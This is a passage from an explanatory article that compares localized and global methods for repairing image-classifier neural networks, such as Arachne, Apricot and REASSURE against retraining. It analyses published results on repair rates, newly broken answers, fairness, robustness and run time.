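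| ImageNet, 10 images | 83.1% | 82.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, 50 images | 83.1% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 82.1% | 66.9% |

Retraining and fine-tuning could both change every weight, yet their results on MNIST differ by 17 percentage points, probably because retraining included the original data, which helped the network keep its correct answers. Including that data seems to have mattered more than limiting the number of weights that could change. PRDNN changed only one layer but still did more damage than retraining in two of the three tests.

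For the ten-label ImageNet network, Fu and Li applied REASSURE to the activations of a late layer, because a linear region in the space of full-sized images involves too many constraints. The patch is therefore local only with respect to those activations, and can affect images that look very different from the ones being repaired. With 50 failing images, retraining kept slightly more accuracy than REASSURE, though it corrected only 96% of them. It also changed the network's outputs on validation images by an average of 0.50, compared with 0.008 for REASSURE, where 1 is the maximum. A large change in outputs is not always damage, since some answers improve and others keep the same label.

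### Sixteen methods on five data sets

You and colleagues made the broadest comparison of localized and global repair. They ran 16 of the 36 methods in their catalogue, six that act on the whole model, two on layers and eight on neurons, on these image classifiers:

| Data set | Network | Labels | Accuracy before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet5 | 10 | 97.90% |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 2 | 90.33% |
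| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 10 | 86.22% |
| CIFAR10S (CIFAR-10 with some images in grey) | ResNet18 | 10 | 65.54% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 1,000 | 71.70% |

When a method needed extra data, the team took it from a separate repair set. They chose the best repaired network on validation images, measured the results on test images and repeated each run three times. This procedure is stricter than many of the original evaluations, some of which used test images during the repair. The table shows the average results, with changes in accuracy measured from the level before repair.

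| Level | Change in accuracy | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | -0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | -1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

On these averages, whole-model methods corrected about twice as many errors as neuron-level methods and were the only group to improve accuracy. They also introduced slightly more errors in answers that had been correct. Layer-level methods introduced the fewest errors and corrected the fewest.

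The repair rates are percentages of the errors, although the printed formula differs, so a high repair rate may add little accuracy. Apricot, a whole-model method, corrected more than 70% of the MNIST network's errors, but accuracy rose by only 1.18% because there were few errors to correct.

A method with a high repair rate can also introduce many new errors. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections disturb it less, fixed 36.49% of the errors in one case but made 12.39% of all answers newly wrong. These figures fit its result on CIFAR10S, which has 10,000 test images. It would have corrected about 1,260 images and made about 1,240 newly wrong. Accuracy would be almost unchanged, but anyone who relied on the original network's correct answers would notice the new errors.

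You et al. also counted how often a repair fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. This happened in only 11 of 63 cases, 10 of which used whole-model methods.

### Robustness, fairness and time

The study also measured how often adversarial images fooled the repaired networks. On MNIST, Apricot and Editable Training reduced the attack's success rate by about 70% or more. Changing the whole model did not always help, however. HUDD, which groups failing images by the network's internal responses to them and then retrains on similar images, made networks more vulnerable on every data set. Among the neuron-level methods, I-REPAIR was one of the three best on three data sets, and Arachne was one of the three worst on three.

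To measure fairness, the team compared the network's true and false positive rates between groups on UTKFace and CIFAR10S. INNER, a neuron-level method, gave the best results, reducing the difference between groups by 33.66% on UTKFace and 8.23% on CIFAR10S. The layer-level method 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to find minimal changes to part of a network, increased the difference by 44.06% on UTKFace. Because the difference started small, this was a rise from about 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1.

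Localized methods were often, but not always, faster than global ones. On MNIST, REASSURE took 13 seconds, 3M-DNN 17 seconds and Arachne 72 seconds, while Apricot took almost 14 hours because it trains about 20 additional networks. On ImageNet, INNER took just over two hours and HUDD took 12 hours, but CARE took 65 hours and I-REPAIR more than 144, even though both change only a small part of the network.

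Most methods did worse on the larger networks. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on MNIST to 2.62% on CIFAR10S, and on ImageNet it reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne repaired at most 0.34% of the ImageNet errors. Fine-tuning methods such as DeepRepair, which trains on images altered to resemble the failures, declined less. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small models. But the data sets also became harder as the networks grew, with ImageNet having 100 times as many labels as MNIST, so the decline may come partly from the task. The study didn't include any transformers.

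### The cases missing from the averages

Sixteen methods on five data sets would make 80 cases, so the 63 leave out 17. The table of run times shows which ones.

| Level | Cases included | Accuracy fell by over 10% | Method crashed or did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 25 of 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Layer | 6 of 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuron | 32 of 40 | 0 | 8 |

All five repairs that the team excluded for ruining a network came from whole-model methods, three of them from Editable Training. If each had reduced accuracy by only 10%, the smallest drop possible, including them would lower the whole-model average from +0.17% to about -1.5%, which is worse than the neuron-level average of -1.01%.

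Leaving these cases out makes sense for a user who would check the repaired network and discard it if it were ruined, but less sense for estimating how much damage a kind of edit tends to do. Excluding them has less effect on the count of successful repairs. Even if the five ruined networks count as failures, whole-model methods succeeded in 10 of 30 cases, while layer-level and neuron-level methods together succeeded in 1 of 38.

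Six cases are also very few for judging layer-level repair. Four come from 3M-DNN, which the team limited to one part of each network to save time. The other two come from REASSURE, which needs at least three fully connected layers in a row and doesn't edit an existing layer. The average is therefore weak evidence about methods such as PRDNN that solve for new weights in a chosen layer.

The missing cases also distort the comparison of negative flip rates, because some methods ran only on certain data sets. Three whole-model methods and five neuron-level methods completed all five data sets. For these eight methods, the published negative flip rates average about 1.3% for the whole-model methods and 1.8% for the neuron-level ones, which reverses the original order.

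### How strongly a method changes the weights

Methods at the same level also differ greatly in how aggressively they edit. I-REPAIR trains the weights it selects by backpropagation. Its average negative flip rate was 4.05%, and it severely reduced accuracy on four data sets. GenMuNN also selects weights but strictly limits how far they can change. It did almost no damage, but it repaired nothing on four of the five data sets.

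VeRe, the verifier-guided method, had a negative flip rate of 0.06%. But it ran only on CIFAR-10, because the tested version works only on fully connected layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Its repair rate was also in the lowest group.

The neuron-level average combines these very different methods. I-REPAIR and INNER, which train the selected neurons, broke about 4% of answers on average. The other six methods broke about 0.7%. DeepRepair, which can change every weight, broke 0.48% on the same five data sets as I-REPAIR, about an eighth as many as I-REPAIR broke.

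You et al. themselves note that more radical changes usually correct more errors and break more correct answers. The level at which a method acts therefore can't explain the results on its own. A better test of localization would run the same training procedure on all the weights and then on a selected subset, adjusting the strength of each run until both corrected the same number of errors.

### Arachne compared with retraining

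Sohn and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about localized edits in 2019. They compared Arachne with retraining on a CIFAR-10 classifier that often mistook cats for dogs. They gave both methods five of these errors and 200 correctly classified images, and repeated each repair 30 times. The table shows the average effect on the 10,000 test images, rounded to whole images.

| Correct label | Arachne corrected | Arachne broke | Retraining corrected | Retraining broke |
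|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 6 | 200 | 4 |
| Dog | 13 | 51 | 33 | 92 |
| Eight other labels | 3 | 41 | 316 | 356 |
| Total | 106 | 98 | 549 | 452 |

On the eight labels unrelated to the targeted error, retraining made almost nine times as many correct answers wrong as Arachne did, which supports the team's conclusion that retraining disturbs untargeted behaviour more. But retraining also corrected many errors on those labels, so its net loss was 40 correct answers, close to Arachne's 38. Across all ten labels, retraining added 97 correct answers and Arachne added 8.

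Arachne broke fewer correct answers in total than retraining because it changed fewer answers overall, and it also corrected fewer errors. Retraining did less damage per correction on both data sets. For every 100 errors corrected, Arachne broke about 92 correct answers and retraining broke 82. On the clothing images, where the target was shirts misread as T-shirts, Arachne corrected 67 images and broke 89, while retraining corrected 141 and broke 122.

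The team counted a repair as successful if it corrected at least one of the five failing images without breaking any of the 200 passing ones, a definition that favoured cautious edits. For the second most common CIFAR-10 error, birds labelled as deer, retraining corrected 75% of the failing images on average and Arachne corrected 44%. But only 20% of retraining attempts were successful, compared with 80% of Arachne's.

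Sohn and colleagues describe their retraining baseline as too simplistic. It used only the 205 images, whereas a team with the original training data could use all of it. But they had stopped the network's original training early, so further training may have had unusually large room to improve it. They also used test accuracy to decide how long to retrain, which somewhat favours retraining in a comparison on test images.

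### Why both results can hold

By the measures that You and colleagues use, Arachne had a repair rate of 3.5% and a negative flip rate of 1.0% in the cat-and-dog test, compared with 18.3% and 4.5% for retraining. As in the larger study, the global edit corrected more errors, broke more correct answers and left the network more accurate overall. The two papers differ mainly over which of these outcomes matters.

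The two studies also count different errors. You et al. measure the repair rate over every error in the test set, whereas Arachne is meant to remove a particular kind. A method that corrected most cats labelled as dogs and nothing else would have a low repair rate in their study, even if that was what its user wanted.

In a later experiment, the Arachne team used the revised version to target the three most common errors in each of five image classifiers and compared it with Apricot. Arachne removed an average of 61.3% of the targeted errors on unseen images, compared with 10.2% for Apricot. But Arachne lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 points on average, while Apricot raised it by about 0.2. The team had adapted Apricot to target specific errors and shortened its training to save time, and Apricot left two of the classifiers unchanged. Apricot's accuracy advantage was less consistent in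 the study by You and colleagues, where it left the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR10S networks slightly less accurate than Arachne did (85.93% against 86.21%, and 65.11% against 65.39%).

A localized edit may be worth a small loss of accuracy elsewhere if a user wants to correct one dangerous confusion quickly. For general improvement, the evidence favours global training with enough of the original data to protect correct answers. If people depend on particular answers staying the same, the user has to measure the negative flip rate directly, because neither a localized edit nor a gain in overall accuracy ensures that those answers are preserved.

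### Keeping the original network as a check

Another way to limit damage is to keep the original network and combine its answers with those of the repaired one. You et al. tested five ways of doing this, including soft voting, which averages the two networks' probabilities. In the results they show, for a UTKFace network repaired by Apricot, combining the networks reduced the side effects on fairness, robustness and previously correct answers, while accuracy stayed relatively high. This protection doesn't depend on which weights the repair changed.

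The drawbacks are that both networks have to run on every input and that the original can override a correct repair. In the example, the original network gives B a probability of 0.38 on the failing input. Raising the h1-to-B weight from 0.7 to 0.9 increases this to 0.52, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.45, so the combined answer is still A. The weight would have to rise above 1.03 for the combined answer to be B.
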